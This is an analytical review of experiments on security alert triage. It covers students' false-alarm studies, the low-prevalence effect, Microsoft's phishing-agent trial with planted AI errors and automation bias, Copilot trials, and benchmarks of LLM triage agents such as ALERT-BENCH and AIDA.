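The recall results are inconclusive. The median rose slightly, but the mean fell by nine points. Recall is a very coarse measure here because, with only seven real alerts, one extra miss lowers a person's score by 14 points. A rough 95% interval for the change in the mean, calculated from the published standard deviations, runs from a gain of three points to a loss of 21. A loss near 21 points would matter a great deal to a SOC.

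In the thesis, Roden reached a different conclusion from the same participants' results. Roden counted only two of the 86% group's alerts as real and 48 as false. With those labels, mean recall was 0.84 in the 50% group and 0.98 in the 86% group, and Roden argued that analysts who see a lot of harmless activity become very good at noticing anything unusual. In the 2023 paper, five more of the alerts counted as real, and the 86% group's mean recall was 0.69. The published data, *Cry Wolf simulated events*, comes in two versions that differ in the travel times of five alerts, which probably explains the change.

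If the original two alerts kept their labels, the new figure implies that people escalated the other five only about 57% of the time. The labels of those five alerts therefore determine whether more false alarms appear to help or harm recall. The recalculated precision doesn't depend on them in the same way. Under the thesis's labels, precision also fell from 0.75 to 0.17, even though the share of false alerts that people correctly dismissed rose from 0.68 to 0.74.

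### When real attacks are rare

Even the 86% group's queue had a far higher share of attacks than many real queues. Sawyer and Hancock tested a much lower share in *Hacking the Human* (2018). According to Roden, 30 people each examined 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks, depending on the group. Before starting, everyone had to catch at least 80% of the attacks in a practice set where half of the emails were malicious. Attacks were most likely to succeed in the 1% group. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate, so each fivefold drop in the rate, for example, lowered accuracy by about the same amount.

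In the 1% condition, though, each person saw only three attacks, so if the groups were equal in size, the result is based on about 30 decisions.

Layman and Roden suggest that misses rise significantly only when real alerts are very rare, which would explain why they didn't find the effect. Signal detection theory gives a plausible reason. Suppose a share $\pi$ of alerts are real, and a person wants to minimise the total cost of their mistakes. They should escalate when the evidence in front of them is more likely under an attack than under harmless activity by at least a factor of

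$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}},$$

where $C_{FP}$ and $C_{FN}$ are again the costs of a false positive and a miss.

| Share of alerts that are real | Factor needed if both errors cost the same | Factor needed if a miss costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 14% | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 99 | 9.9 |

Someone who considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm should still escalate in the 14% queue when the evidence leans slightly towards harmless. In the 1% queue, they should escalate only alerts with strong evidence of an attack, so they will miss more of the subtle attacks. Some of the students seem to have thought this way. One in the 86% group reported escalating many doubtful alerts "so that a threat would not go unnoticed".

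People also have to learn that attacks are rare before they become stricter. Layman and Roden gave their participants 50 alerts and no feedback, so the experiment might have missed an effect that would build up over weeks on the job.

But people can start to miss more targets before targets become very rare. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the hit rate fell from 58% when half of the images contained a target to 40% when a tenth did, while correct rejections rose from 98% to 99.6%. From those averages, $d'$, the standard measure of how well people tell targets from non-targets, works out at about 2.3 and 2.4. People could tell the difference about as well as before but had become more reluctant to say "target". *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees* reports a shift at even higher target rates, with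 13% of targets missed when they were common and 29% when they made up half of the comparisons. Forensic trainees did not miss significantly fewer than novices.

Those tasks differ greatly from reading alerts, and the effect has not replicated well in phishing. Wei (2023), in *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, tried to replicate it using real emails, with attack rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 20%. Neither the miss rate nor people's readiness to say "phishing" differed significantly between the groups. This null result is also weak evidence, because at such low rates each person judges few attacks. The effect is probably real in some settings, so a SOC where 2% of alerts are real attacks shouldn't assume that its analysts will catch attacks as often as people do in experiments where half the cases are attacks.

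### What practice and knowledge change

One possible remedy is to train people on many more attacks than they will meet at work. Dutt, Ahn and colleagues (2012), in *Modeling the Effects of Base-rates on Cyber Threat Detection Performance*, gave 38 people ten practice rounds of 25 network events. Each round contained three threats (12%) for 20 of the participants and 13 threats (52%) for the other 18. Everyone then took the same test, in which eight of 25 events were threats. An event counted as a threat if it came from outside the company and had set off an alert. Participants had to work out this rule using only their score after each practice round.

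People who had practised on many threats caught 81% of those in the test, compared with 37% for the others. Their false positive rate was 8%, compared with 4% for the others, but the difference was not significant. Layman and Roden cite the experiment as showing fewer false alarms after practice on many threats, although that group's false positive rate was the higher one in the test. The test had eight threats and 17 harmless events, so precision was a little over 80% in both groups.

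The participants' written explanations suggest why. After practising on many threats, people mostly looked at the two things that mattered, where the user was and whether there was an alert. Those who had seen few threats paid less attention to the alerts and often looked for the word "malicious" in the description, an unreliable clue. Practice on many threats therefore improved people's judgement, rather than only making them more willing to escalate.

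It is less clear whether this effect would last after a return to a normal workload. Dutt and colleagues fitted a simple model to their participants' behaviour and used it to predict results on a test where one event in 25 was a threat. After practice on many threats, predicted recall was 76% and the false positive rate was 16%, which gives a precision of about 17%. After practice on few threats, predicted recall was 46% and the false positive rate was 4%, which gives a precision of about 32%. If the model is right, a trainer would be choosing between fewer misses and fewer false positives.

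General security knowledge appears to help reduce both errors. In *Effects of cyber security knowledge on attack detection*, Ben-Asher and Gonzalez (2015) showed people with and without security knowledge a series of events on a small simulated network. Four of the five scenarios included an attack, such as a defaced website or stolen data. People with more security knowledge were better at detecting malicious events and less likely to classify harmless ones as malicious. But deciding whether a whole sequence amounted to an attack also took knowledge of the particular network. This fits the examples of the furniture shop and the old Java versions, where the analyst needed a fact about the customer more than general security knowledge. However, the participants differed in how much they knew about security, not in how well they knew the network, so the experiment tests the value of local knowledge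 only indirectly.

Roden's thesis also credits experience with improving precision. Its two participants with a background in security averaged 0.77, compared with 0.49 for the novices. However, both were in the 50% group, where average precision was 0.75. The two experienced participants correctly dismissed 72% of false alerts, compared with 70% for novices, and their recall was 0.90, compared with 0.89. Two people are too few to show that expertise makes no difference, but their apparent advantage in precision comes from the mix of alerts, as does the thesis's main finding.

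Roden and Layman (2020), in *Cry Wolf*, checked which alerts people most often got wrong. Four of the difficult ones for the 50% group were false alarms involving mobile phones. The playbook explained that phones abroad often connect through their home country first, but the explanation came near the end, and Roden and Layman suspect that people hadn't read it or had forgotten it. Two others involved trips between European cities with travel times so short that escalating them was arguably sensible, so these errors are partly disagreements with the answer key.

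### From students to working analysts

Only ten of the 52 participants in the false-alarm experiment answered at least five of seven basic networking questions correctly. The participants also had little at stake and spent about half as long on the task as Roden had hoped. The fastest quarter, all of them from the two classes, caught fewer real alerts. In some ways, though, the task was easier than a working analyst's, because the playbook told participants nearly everything they needed, there was only one type of alert, and they stopped after about 15 minutes. An analyst would face dozens of alert types over a full shift, but could also check other logs or phone the user. It is hard to know which set of differences matters more.

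Experimenters also have a practical reason for avoiding realistic attack rates. In *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load in the Recognition of Phishing Emails*, half of the emails were phishing, because a realistic mix would have required people to judge many more. To show someone seven real alerts at a rate of 1%, Layman and Roden would have needed 700 alerts, which would take over four hours at the 86% group's pace of 21 seconds each. Layman and Roden's groups saw different numbers of real alerts. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes a design that avoids this problem by keeping the attack alerts the same and changing only the number of irrelevant alerts.

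*SIR-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI incident-response agents, gives a rule of thumb that professional tier 2 analysts under time pressure catch 85–90% of real attacks and reject 70–80% of false positives. The figures come from unspecified "SOC operational data", not an experiment. If they are about right, the students rejected false alerts roughly as well as professionals do but caught a smaller share of real attacks.

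Both sets of results are worse than the 95% rejection rate in the earlier calculations. Suppose an analyst confirms 78% of real alerts and 25% of false ones, roughly as the students did. This analyst, reviewing alerts from the detector that flags 20 malicious events and 1,000 harmless ones a day, would pass on about 16 malicious events and 250 harmless ones. Precision would rise from 2% to only 6%, instead of 26%, and the analyst would wrongly dismiss about four malicious events a day. In the model with too few analysts, full review would be worthwhile only if a miss cost less than about 24 times as much as a false alarm, down from 68.

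Nobody appears to have repeated the false-alarm experiment with professional analysts. The nearest recent work includes the unaided control group in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), which recruited security analysts, and a small test in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations*. In that test, four analysts at an Indonesian telecoms company reviewed queues of past alerts without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. When one of the software methods had picked the queue, every alert they escalated was real. The researchers take this as a sign that such queues make triage more consistent, but about 96% of the alerts that method selects are real, so almost any choice of alerts to escalate would have been mostly correct.

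Three of the analysts reviewed the same ordinary queue of alerts and escalated 62%, 17% and 24% of them. They agreed with one another no more often than chance would predict, and their precision ranged from 14% to 80%. The researchers scored them against the original verdicts of the company's analysts, so some decisions counted as errors may have been correct.

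## Experiments on people who see an AI verdict

An analyst who can see the software's verdict has evidence that the students sorting impossible-travel alerts lacked. The verdict may help, but it may also lead the analyst to look less carefully at everything else. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs and tending to discount information that contradicts them. In alert triage, this bias can lead an analyst to let a false positive stand by accepting a wrong "malicious" verdict, or to miss an attack by accepting a wrong "harmless" one.

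To measure how seeing an AI verdict affects people's judgments, an experiment must include some wrong verdicts and a comparison group that sees no verdicts. A trial at Microsoft included both, and its subjects were professional analysts.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), by James Bono of Microsoft, reports a trial of an AI agent that reads emails employees have reported as suspicious, judges each one malicious or not malicious, and writes a short justification. In normal use, people review only the emails the agent judges malicious.

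Bono began with 93 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders and security researchers decided that 11 were malicious and 82 were harmless. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono planted errors for analysts to catch. To make a miss, Bono took a malicious email, changed the agent's verdict to "not malicious" and attached a justification written for a similar harmless email. For example, a phishing email posing as Microsoft 365 came with the justification for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. The pool of planted errors contained ten misses and five false positives.

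Each of the 167 analysts, none of them Microsoft staff, judged a queue of 25 emails made up as follows.

| | Agent's verdict: malicious | Agent's verdict: not malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Really malicious | 4 | 1 (planted miss) |
| Really harmless | 1 (planted false positive) | 19 |

The agent therefore had a precision and recall of 80% on every queue, which Bono says is close to Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples. Random assignment put the analysts in three groups:

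- The Control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The Aware group (56) saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open its justification. The five emails the agent had flagged came first. Bono told this group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its harmless ones were correct.
- The Blind group (59) also got the flagged emails first, but saw no verdicts and didn't know that an AI had ordered the queue.

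For each email, all three groups could see a screenshot, the source text, the links, pictures of the linked pages, and cleaned copies of any attachments. They couldn't change their answers. The Aware group judged all 25 emails, including the 20 that the product would have closed, so the results can show what happens with and without review of those 20.

Pay depended on speed and accuracy. A correct answer earned four points on a malicious email and one point on a harmless one, because misses do more harm than false positives in real work. Bono multiplied each person's percentile for accuracy by their percentile for speed. The top tenth received $85, the second tenth $70, the third tenth $55, and everyone else who made an honest attempt $35. The queue held five malicious and 20 harmless emails, so a person could score 20 of the 40 points by giving every email the same label, whether malicious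 or harmless. The analysis excluded 13 responses that scored below 40%.

### What the analysts did with the verdicts

The results are clearest in terms of how often the analysts' answers matched the agent's verdict. The Control group never saw the verdicts, so its match rate shows how often people would have agreed anyway.

| Agent's verdict | Aware group agreed | Control group agreed | Difference |
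|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% | 6 points, not significant |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% | 6 points, not significant |
| Not malicious, correct | 86% | 65% | 21 points |
| Not malicious, wrong | 46% | 17% | 29 points |

Among the emails that the agent had cleared, analysts missed 46% of the planted malicious ones when they could see the agent's verdict, compared with 17% when they couldn't. They also wrongly flagged far fewer harmless emails when they could see the verdict.

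This example scales these rates up to 500 emails, 100 of them malicious. The agent flags 80 malicious emails and 20 harmless ones, and clears 20 malicious emails and 380 harmless ones. If analysts check only the flagged emails, they dismiss 12% of the 80 real attacks, which adds about 10 misses to the agent's 20. They accept 54% of the 20 false positives, so about 11 remain. The other rows are calculated the same way.

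| Who decides | Misses | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 20 | 20 |
| Agent, then analysts check what it flagged | 30 | 11 |
| Agent, then analysts check everything with verdicts visible | 19 | 64 |
| Unaided analysts | 18 | 143 |

No row has both the fewest false positives and the fewest misses. Positive-only review roughly halves the false positives but raises the misses by half. Checking everything leaves the misses about the same but triples the false positives, because there are very many harmless emails and analysts wrongly flag 14% of them.

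Bono compares the assisted analysts with the unaided ones but never with the agent alone. With the original emails and the agent's original verdicts, assisted analysts under positive-only review had a precision of 1.00, against 0.42 for the Control group, and a recall of 0.88, against 0.79. The agent alone had a recall of 1.00 and no false positives on those emails, so the human check could not improve on it and lost 12% of the attacks.

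The result is the same with the planted errors included. The trial's main accuracy measure is the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. Assisted analysts averaged 0.77 and unaided analysts 0.53. The agent alone had a precision and recall of 0.80, so its F1 score was also 0.80. By this measure, the agent alone did slightly better than the assisted analysts in both scenarios.

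### Which pile is worth checking

F1 gives no special weight to misses, so it's better to compare the harm from each type of error directly. On the 100 emails that the agent flagged, analysts removed about nine false positives and added about ten misses. That trade is worthwhile only if missing a phishing email does no more harm than a false positive, which almost nobody believes.

Among the 400 emails the agent had cleared, analysts caught 54% of the 20 attacks, or about 11, and wrongly flagged about 53 harmless emails. That is about five false positives for each attack caught, so considering errors alone, the check is worthwhile if a miss is more than five times as harmful as a false positive. If analysts accepted the agent's malicious verdicts and checked only the emails it had cleared, the 500 emails would produce about nine misses and 73 false positives.

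This is the opposite of the product's design. Bono supports closing the cleared emails without review because analysts shown a harmless verdict are likely to agree with it anyway and reviewing the emails takes significant time. The cleared emails did make up 20 of the 25 in each queue, but the benefit of reviewing them is hard to call minimal when analysts caught more than half of the planted misses. That benefit shrinks when attacks are rarer. About 12% of the emails in Bono's original sample were malicious, and at that rate, with the same agent accuracy, each missed attack that analysts caught would come with about nine false positives instead of five. If the agent missed no attacks, as on the original 93 emails, analysts would have none to catch among the cleared emails.

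### Testing the claim that analysts don't rubber-stamp

Bono concludes that the analysts "do not simply 'rubber stamp' agent verdicts". The evidence mostly supports this for malicious verdicts. Analysts in the Aware group rejected 46% of the planted false positives, although the agent had given a plausible reason for each. They also rejected 12% of the correct malicious verdicts.

An analyst who copied all 25 of the AI's verdicts would have scored 35 points out of 40 and finished quickly. Calculated from the published rates, the average score was about 33 points for the Aware group and 29 for the Control group. So the analysts did exercise independent judgement, but on average it lowered their scores.

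Time spent is a second, weaker piece of evidence. The Aware group spent 53% longer than the Control group on each malicious email, 2.8 minutes against 1.9. (The paper gives these times in seconds, but at that rate the whole queue of 25 emails would have taken under a minute.) Bono takes the extra time as a sign of care, but the Aware group also had the agent's justification to read, and it met four of its five malicious emails at the start of the queue, when people are still learning the task. The Control group's malicious emails could appear anywhere in the queue. The Blind group saw its emails in the same order as the Aware group, so comparing the two would show how much of the extra time came from the order.

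The claim holds up much less well for harmless verdicts. The 29-point rise in misses is the largest effect of the verdicts on any kind of email. The paper reports this rise plainly but uses it to argue against showing analysts the cleared emails, while the abstract limits the "rubber-stamping" claim to malicious verdicts.

Greater agreement isn't necessarily a mistake, however. The analysts knew that only 5% of harmless verdicts were wrong, and a miss cost them four times as many points as a false positive. By the signal-detection rule that calls for stricter judgement when attacks are rare, they should have overruled a harmless verdict only when the rest of the evidence favoured an attack by a factor of at least

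$$\frac{0.95}{0.05} \times \frac{1}{4} = 4.75.$$

When one email in five is malicious, the required factor without the verdict is 1. A sensible analyst who trusted the stated accuracy would therefore miss more attacks.

The results fit that explanation fairly well. On the cleared emails, $d'$ was about 1.2 in the Aware group and 1.3 in the Control group. The Aware group was nearly as good at telling the emails apart, but much less willing to flag one. Across the 400 cleared emails in the example, showing the verdicts adds about six misses and prevents about 80 false positives. An organisation would do better to hide the verdicts if it considers a miss more than 14 times as bad as a false positive.

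The order of the queue may also have contributed. For the Aware group, the planted miss always came among the last 20 emails, where it was the only attack. For the Control group, it could come anywhere in the queue, among four other attacks. Analysts in the Aware group who had worked through five flagged emails and then a long run of newsletters may have stopped expecting attacks, as people did in some of the experiments on rare targets. The Blind group's results could again separate the two explanations, but the published breakdown by verdict type covers only the other two groups.

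### How much weight the trial can bear

Each analyst saw only one planted miss and one planted false positive, so the 46% and 17% are about 26 of 56 people and nine of 52. A rough 95% interval for the increase in misses runs from 12 to 46 points, so the effect is almost certainly real but its size is very uncertain. For the planted false positives, the interval runs from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 25. The trial didn't find that seeing a wrong malicious verdict makes analysts more likely to accept it, but it could have failed to detect a substantial effect. The data are also too imprecise to show whether checking everything leaves slightly fewer or slightly more misses than the agent alone.

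Bono asked whether assisted analysts' recall would stay close to that of unaided analysts, for example within three percentage points. With the planted errors included, mean recall was 0.70 for assisted analysts under positive-only review and 0.79 for unaided ones. The estimated difference after adjustment for experience was four points, which is outside that range. Bono infers from the lack of statistical significance that the productivity gains come with "no protection costs", but the trial was too small to establish this.

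The planted misses were probably easier to catch than real ones. Bono made them from malicious emails that the agent had correctly identified, and unaided analysts missed these emails about as often as the other malicious emails (17% and 18%). Since people and software tend to miss the same attacks, the 54% rescue rate is probably an upper estimate.

Microsoft also ran the trial on its own product, before general release. That may have influenced the paper's choice of which comparisons to emphasise more than it influenced the data. Bono deserves credit for publishing the planted-error results in enough detail for readers to reach a less favourable conclusion. The headline productivity figure, 6.5 times as many attacks found per analyst minute, also needs careful reading, because it compares assisted analysts who read only flagged emails with unaided analysts who read all of them. Bono attributes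 83% of the gain to the shorter queue.

Finally, each analyst used the agent for a single session and had never used it before. Their reliance on it could grow or shrink over months. Bengio and colleagues report that early experience with a system strongly shapes how people use it later. They also describe a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of using it. If something similar happens to phishing analysts, the 17% miss rate among people without AI would be too low an estimate for a team that had used the agent for a year.

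### Trials of assistants that help with investigation

Other trials have tested broader help from an AI assistant that explains evidence and answers questions. They report gains in accuracy but little about false positives or misses.

*Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of Security Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's security console. In October 2023, 149 people with basic IT skills but no particular security expertise worked in a simulated environment containing a ransomware attack and an email fraud, half of them with Copilot. They answered multiple-choice questions about the attacker's scripts, the facts of the incident and the right response, and wrote a summary. Those with Copilot scored 9.67 out of 15 on the questions, 35% higher than the 7.15 scored by those without it. In a second round, with 147 security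 professionals, the gain was smaller, from 9.07 to 9.74, or 7%.

Windows Central's *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate* gives higher figures for the novices than the whitepaper does, with 44% instead of 35% overall and 73% instead of 43% for questions about remediation. According to the whitepaper, the researchers changed their rules for cleaning the data after circulating a draft in November 2023, so the higher figures probably come from that draft.

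All participants investigated attacks that had really happened in the simulation. Nobody had to decide whether an alert was an attack, so the scores can't be divided into false positives and misses. The researchers also say that the tasks closely matched what Copilot can do, and that real work would match less closely.

Another gap in the trial is that the marking of written summaries did not penalise people for accepting Copilot's mistakes. Novices with Copilot included 10.6 of 15 key facts on average, compared with 5.9 for those without it. They could paste in Copilot's own summary and gain marks for the key facts it got right. The researchers used a language model to mark the summaries but didn't ask it to look for unsupported claims, so if Copilot had invented a detail and the user had left it in, the score for key facts would not have fallen.

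The novices also misjudged how much the tool had helped. They thought it had saved them 38 minutes on average. The Control group took only five minutes longer, though partly because many of its members gave up. Ndichu and colleagues classify the trial as vendor or preprint evidence, separate from peer-reviewed field studies with analysts.

A later trial by Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, found gains of a similar size among 181 administrators troubleshooting sign-ins and devices. Accuracy rose by 34.5% overall, but the gain depended heavily on the type of question. Written answers contained 146% more of the relevant facts, while scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions rose by 12%, which was not significant. Judging an alert may be more like answering a multiple-choice question, since both involve choosing between fixed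 options. An assistant could therefore greatly improve incident reports but do little to help people decide whether an alert is a real incident.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), a nonprofit industry body, ran a comparable study with 148 people whose SOC and incident-response experience varied.

The study tested an investigation agent made by Dropzone AI. The company is a member of the alliance and supported the project, but the alliance says the company had no influence on the content. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the agent or ordinary tools. They investigated two escalated alerts, one about unauthorised access to cloud storage and one about failed logins that suggested an attacker was trying stolen passwords.

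People with the agent finished 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second. They were also more accurate, but sources differ on the size of the gain. The alliance's press release gives gains of 22% and 29%. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives scores of 97% against 86% on the first alert and 85% against 81% on the second, which are relative gains of only 13% and 5%. The figures may differ because accuracy was scored in different ways.

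The correct verdict for both alerts seems to have been "malicious", so the study could not show whether the agent makes people more likely to escalate harmless activity. Neither account mentions any deliberate AI errors. Virtualization Review reports that both groups were about equally confident, at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, and concludes that the gains didn't come from over-reliance. But over-reliance causes errors only when the AI is wrong, and the phishing trial detected it only because Bono had made some of the verdicts wrong.

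### Showing reasons or evidence along with the verdict

In the phishing trial, nearly half of the analysts accepted the planted misses, all of which came with fluent explanations. Explaining verdicts is often suggested as a way to help analysts spot bad ones, but the type of explanation may matter.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) tested four types of explanation on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each person triaged 16 simulated alerts, four with each type.

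| What accompanied the AI's recommendation | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| A confidence bar | 65% |
| Two or three sentences of reasoning | 71% |
| A statement of what would have changed the recommendation | 78% |
| A confidence bar, with reasoning available on request | 82% |

Participants took the longest to use statements of what would have changed the recommendation, and found them the most demanding. Written reasoning, the format the phishing agent uses, was the quickest to use, but novices sometimes accepted it uncritically. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, had no group without AI and didn't report misses and false positives separately. The experiment therefore suggests that some explanations are better than others, but not that any of them is better than no explanation or would have helped people catch more of the misses Bono planted.

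Software can also choose the evidence and leave the conclusion to the person. *ContextBuddy* (2025) describes a tool that selects the most relevant features of a network alert and shows how each one counts for or against different types of attack. Thirteen people, only one of whom had used an intrusion detection system before, classified four alerts under each of three conditions. They were right 65% of the time with all the evidence and no help, and 87% of the time when they saw only the tool's selection. When they could switch between the selection and the full evidence, their accuracy was again 65%. The tool alone was right on 75% of the alerts.

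The 87% is encouraging because it is higher than what either the people or the software achieved alone. In the phishing trial, no version of human review beat both on F1. People did better on both kinds of error. On the alerts chosen as likely false positives, none of the 13 people were right unaided and seven were right with the selection. On the likely misses, the number who were right rose from 11 to 12. But each of those figures comes from only 13 answers, the alerts differed between conditions, and the condition with free choice always came last, when people were tired. Showing that this approach avoids the problem with visible verdicts would take a much larger study with working analysts.

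### Remedies for automation bias

Bengio and colleagues describe a randomised experiment outside security in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably.

Effort probably matters more in a SOC than it did in the phishing trial, where agreeing and disagreeing each took one click. An analyst who accepts a verdict of "harmless" can close the alert, but one who rejects it has to open an investigation and perhaps explain to a colleague why the software is wrong. The extra work therefore falls on the choice that prevents missed attacks. A team could reduce this imbalance by making it as quick to escalate a cleared alert as to close it.

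Bengio and colleagues list several other remedies: giving people accurate expectations of the system, holding them accountable for their decisions, and making them think slowly and deliberately. The phishing trial included versions of the first two. Bono told the Aware group how often each type of verdict was right and paid for accuracy. The analysts still failed to catch 46% of the planted misses, although they might have missed more without those measures.

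Training in AI may help people resist wrong AI advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets gave an answer, received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022. On easier rounds with wrong AI advice, the estimated chance of switching to the wrong answer was 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. The cadets had more training in AI, but they also differed in many other ways and took part three years later, so the cause of the difference is uncertain.

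Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people distrust good advice more often than they follow bad advice. That comparison is doubtful because the 45% seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. The calculation uses 516 cadet trials, which is about the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice agreed with the cadet.

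Because everyone in that experiment answered before seeing the advice, it can't show whether answering first reduces automation bias. A proper test would need a second group that saw the advice immediately. Ghanem's suggestion of judging first is still plausible, though, and the phishing trial allows a rough estimate of what it would do, with the Control group's answers standing in for first judgements:

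| Rule for the 500 emails | Misses | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious if either the analyst or the agent flags it | 3 | 153 |
| Malicious only if both flag it | 34 | 10 |

Neither rule reduces both types of error compared with the agent alone. The analyst and the agent would disagree on about 174 of the 500 emails, 31 of them malicious. Judging first helps by exposing these disagreements, which include 17 of the agent's 20 misses. Someone then has to settle them, and if that person defers to the agent, those 17 emails are still missed.

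Bengio and colleagues also mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests its staff for over-reliance on AI. A SOC could run one much as Bono ran the trial, by adding known attacks with a false harmless verdict to the queue and counting how many the analysts catch. Measuring a catch rate near 50% to within ten percentage points would take about 100 planted attacks across the team. The drill should include both ordinary and difficult attacks. It should also include harmless alerts with a false malicious verdict, or the team may learn to escalate everything.

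## Tests of automated triage on recorded and simulated attacks

Bono's phishing trial relied on planted errors. Other researchers have run triage software on larger sets of alerts whose true causes they know. These tests show which errors full automation would leave for a person to catch. Most use agents, which here means large language models that can search logs before giving a verdict.

### Five ways to organise one model

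*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called ALERT-BENCH. It uses four days of recorded activity, including a multi-stage attack, from a public dataset that labels the attack events. The researchers replayed the recording through a working SIEM and sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 from the attack and 1,022 from ordinary activity. For each alert, an agent had to decide what to search for in the SIEM and then escalate or dismiss the alert.

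Five agents took it, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the same search tools:

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and gives a verdict in one pass.
- ReAct uses each result to choose the next search.
- Self-Consistency runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict.
- Self-Refine investigates, criticises its own verdict and may revise it.
- Chain-of-Verification writes and answers checking questions about its verdict, then may revise it.

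Some of the counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Agent | Attack alerts missed (of 225) | False positives (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
| Self-Refine | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
| ReAct | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

The simplest agent did best, and every agent missed more attack alerts than it raised false positives. Positive-only review would be nearly useless here. A person checking the alerts Direct-Prompt flagged would receive 135, of which 134 were real, so they could correct only one false positive and might dismiss real alerts by mistake. It would be more useful to review the 1,112 alerts Direct-Prompt dismissed, because about one in 12 of them came from the attack.

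### How the agents came to dismiss attacks

Many of the misses began with a search that returned nothing. An agent might look for other activity involving the same address, find none, and take that as a sign that the alert was harmless. But a search can also return nothing because the agent used the wrong term or too short a time window. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%.

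The agents treated empty searches as evidence that an alert was harmless, but these searches were almost no evidence of that. Across the five agents, dismissals that followed only empty searches were right 937 times (82%) and wrong 211 times, and 82% of all the alerts were harmless anyway. The habit looks reasonable in the totals because most alerts are harmless.

Searching more didn't solve the problem. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when no search came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. Part of this gap may be because attacks that leave few traces are harder to recognise. Still, on the 120 attack alerts for which both systems found records, ReAct escalated 79 and Direct-Prompt 85. ReAct seems to have done worse mainly because it more often found no records.

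Self-review then made things worse. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, repairing 16 wrong ones and breaking 79 right ones. Chain-of-Verification repaired 25 and broke 132. The published totals imply that both reviews increased both kinds of error:

| Agent | Misses before and after review | False positives before and after review |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 109 → 115 | 8 → 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 104 → 158 | 16 → 69 |

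In 74 of its 95 reversals, Self-Refine had found no new records and was only reinterpreting the old ones.

The agents also did not investigate more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. They ran between 14% fewer and 25% more searches before a dismissal than before an escalation. Four of the five agents had found fewer records when they dismissed an alert than when they escalated one. A fully automated system should investigate more thoroughly before a dismissal, because a dismissal is final.

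### A separate challenger and judge

Tsegai and colleagues used these findings to design AIDA, which divides the work among four components:

1. The Strategist decides what to search for, and an ordinary program called the Executor runs the searches and records the results, including the empty ones.
2. The Strategist commits to a verdict and cites the evidence for it.
3. The Adversary challenges the verdict. It sees the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's private reasoning.
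4. The Judge makes the final decision or asks for another round of searching. It needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than an empty search.

In one case, the Strategist flagged seven successful email logins within three minutes as an attack. The Adversary's rebuttal was that there were no failed logins and that all seven came from one internal address, as they would if a mail program kept reconnecting. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

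On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed seven attack alerts (3.1%) and raised 12 false positives. It escalated 18.4% of alerts, more than any other agent, but 18.0% of the alerts came from the attack, so nearly all of the extra work for analysts was on real attack alerts.

The debate probably had little to do with the fall in misses. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time removing a false positive. Without the Adversary and the Judge, there would have been 43 false positives and the same seven misses. The Judge could also ask for more evidence, which might have helped it catch some missed attacks, but it never did so with GPT-4.1.

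A smaller experiment with 300 of the alerts, 54 of them from the attack, supports the same conclusion. The Strategist alone and the full system each missed four attack alerts, but the Strategist alone raised five false positives and the full system raised one. The researchers instructed the Strategist not to assume an alert is harmless just because it finds no related events, and to treat dismissing an attack as worse than escalating a harmless alert. Those instructions and the better handling of searches are a more likely explanation for the lower miss rate. The researchers had also adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording, which may have helped.

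### One attack counted 225 times

Of the 225 attack alerts, 126 came from the attacker guessing the addresses of web directories and 94 from scanning a WordPress site for weaknesses. A SOC that properly investigated any one of these alerts would probably discover the scanning, so missing 40% of attack alerts is different from missing 40% of attacks.

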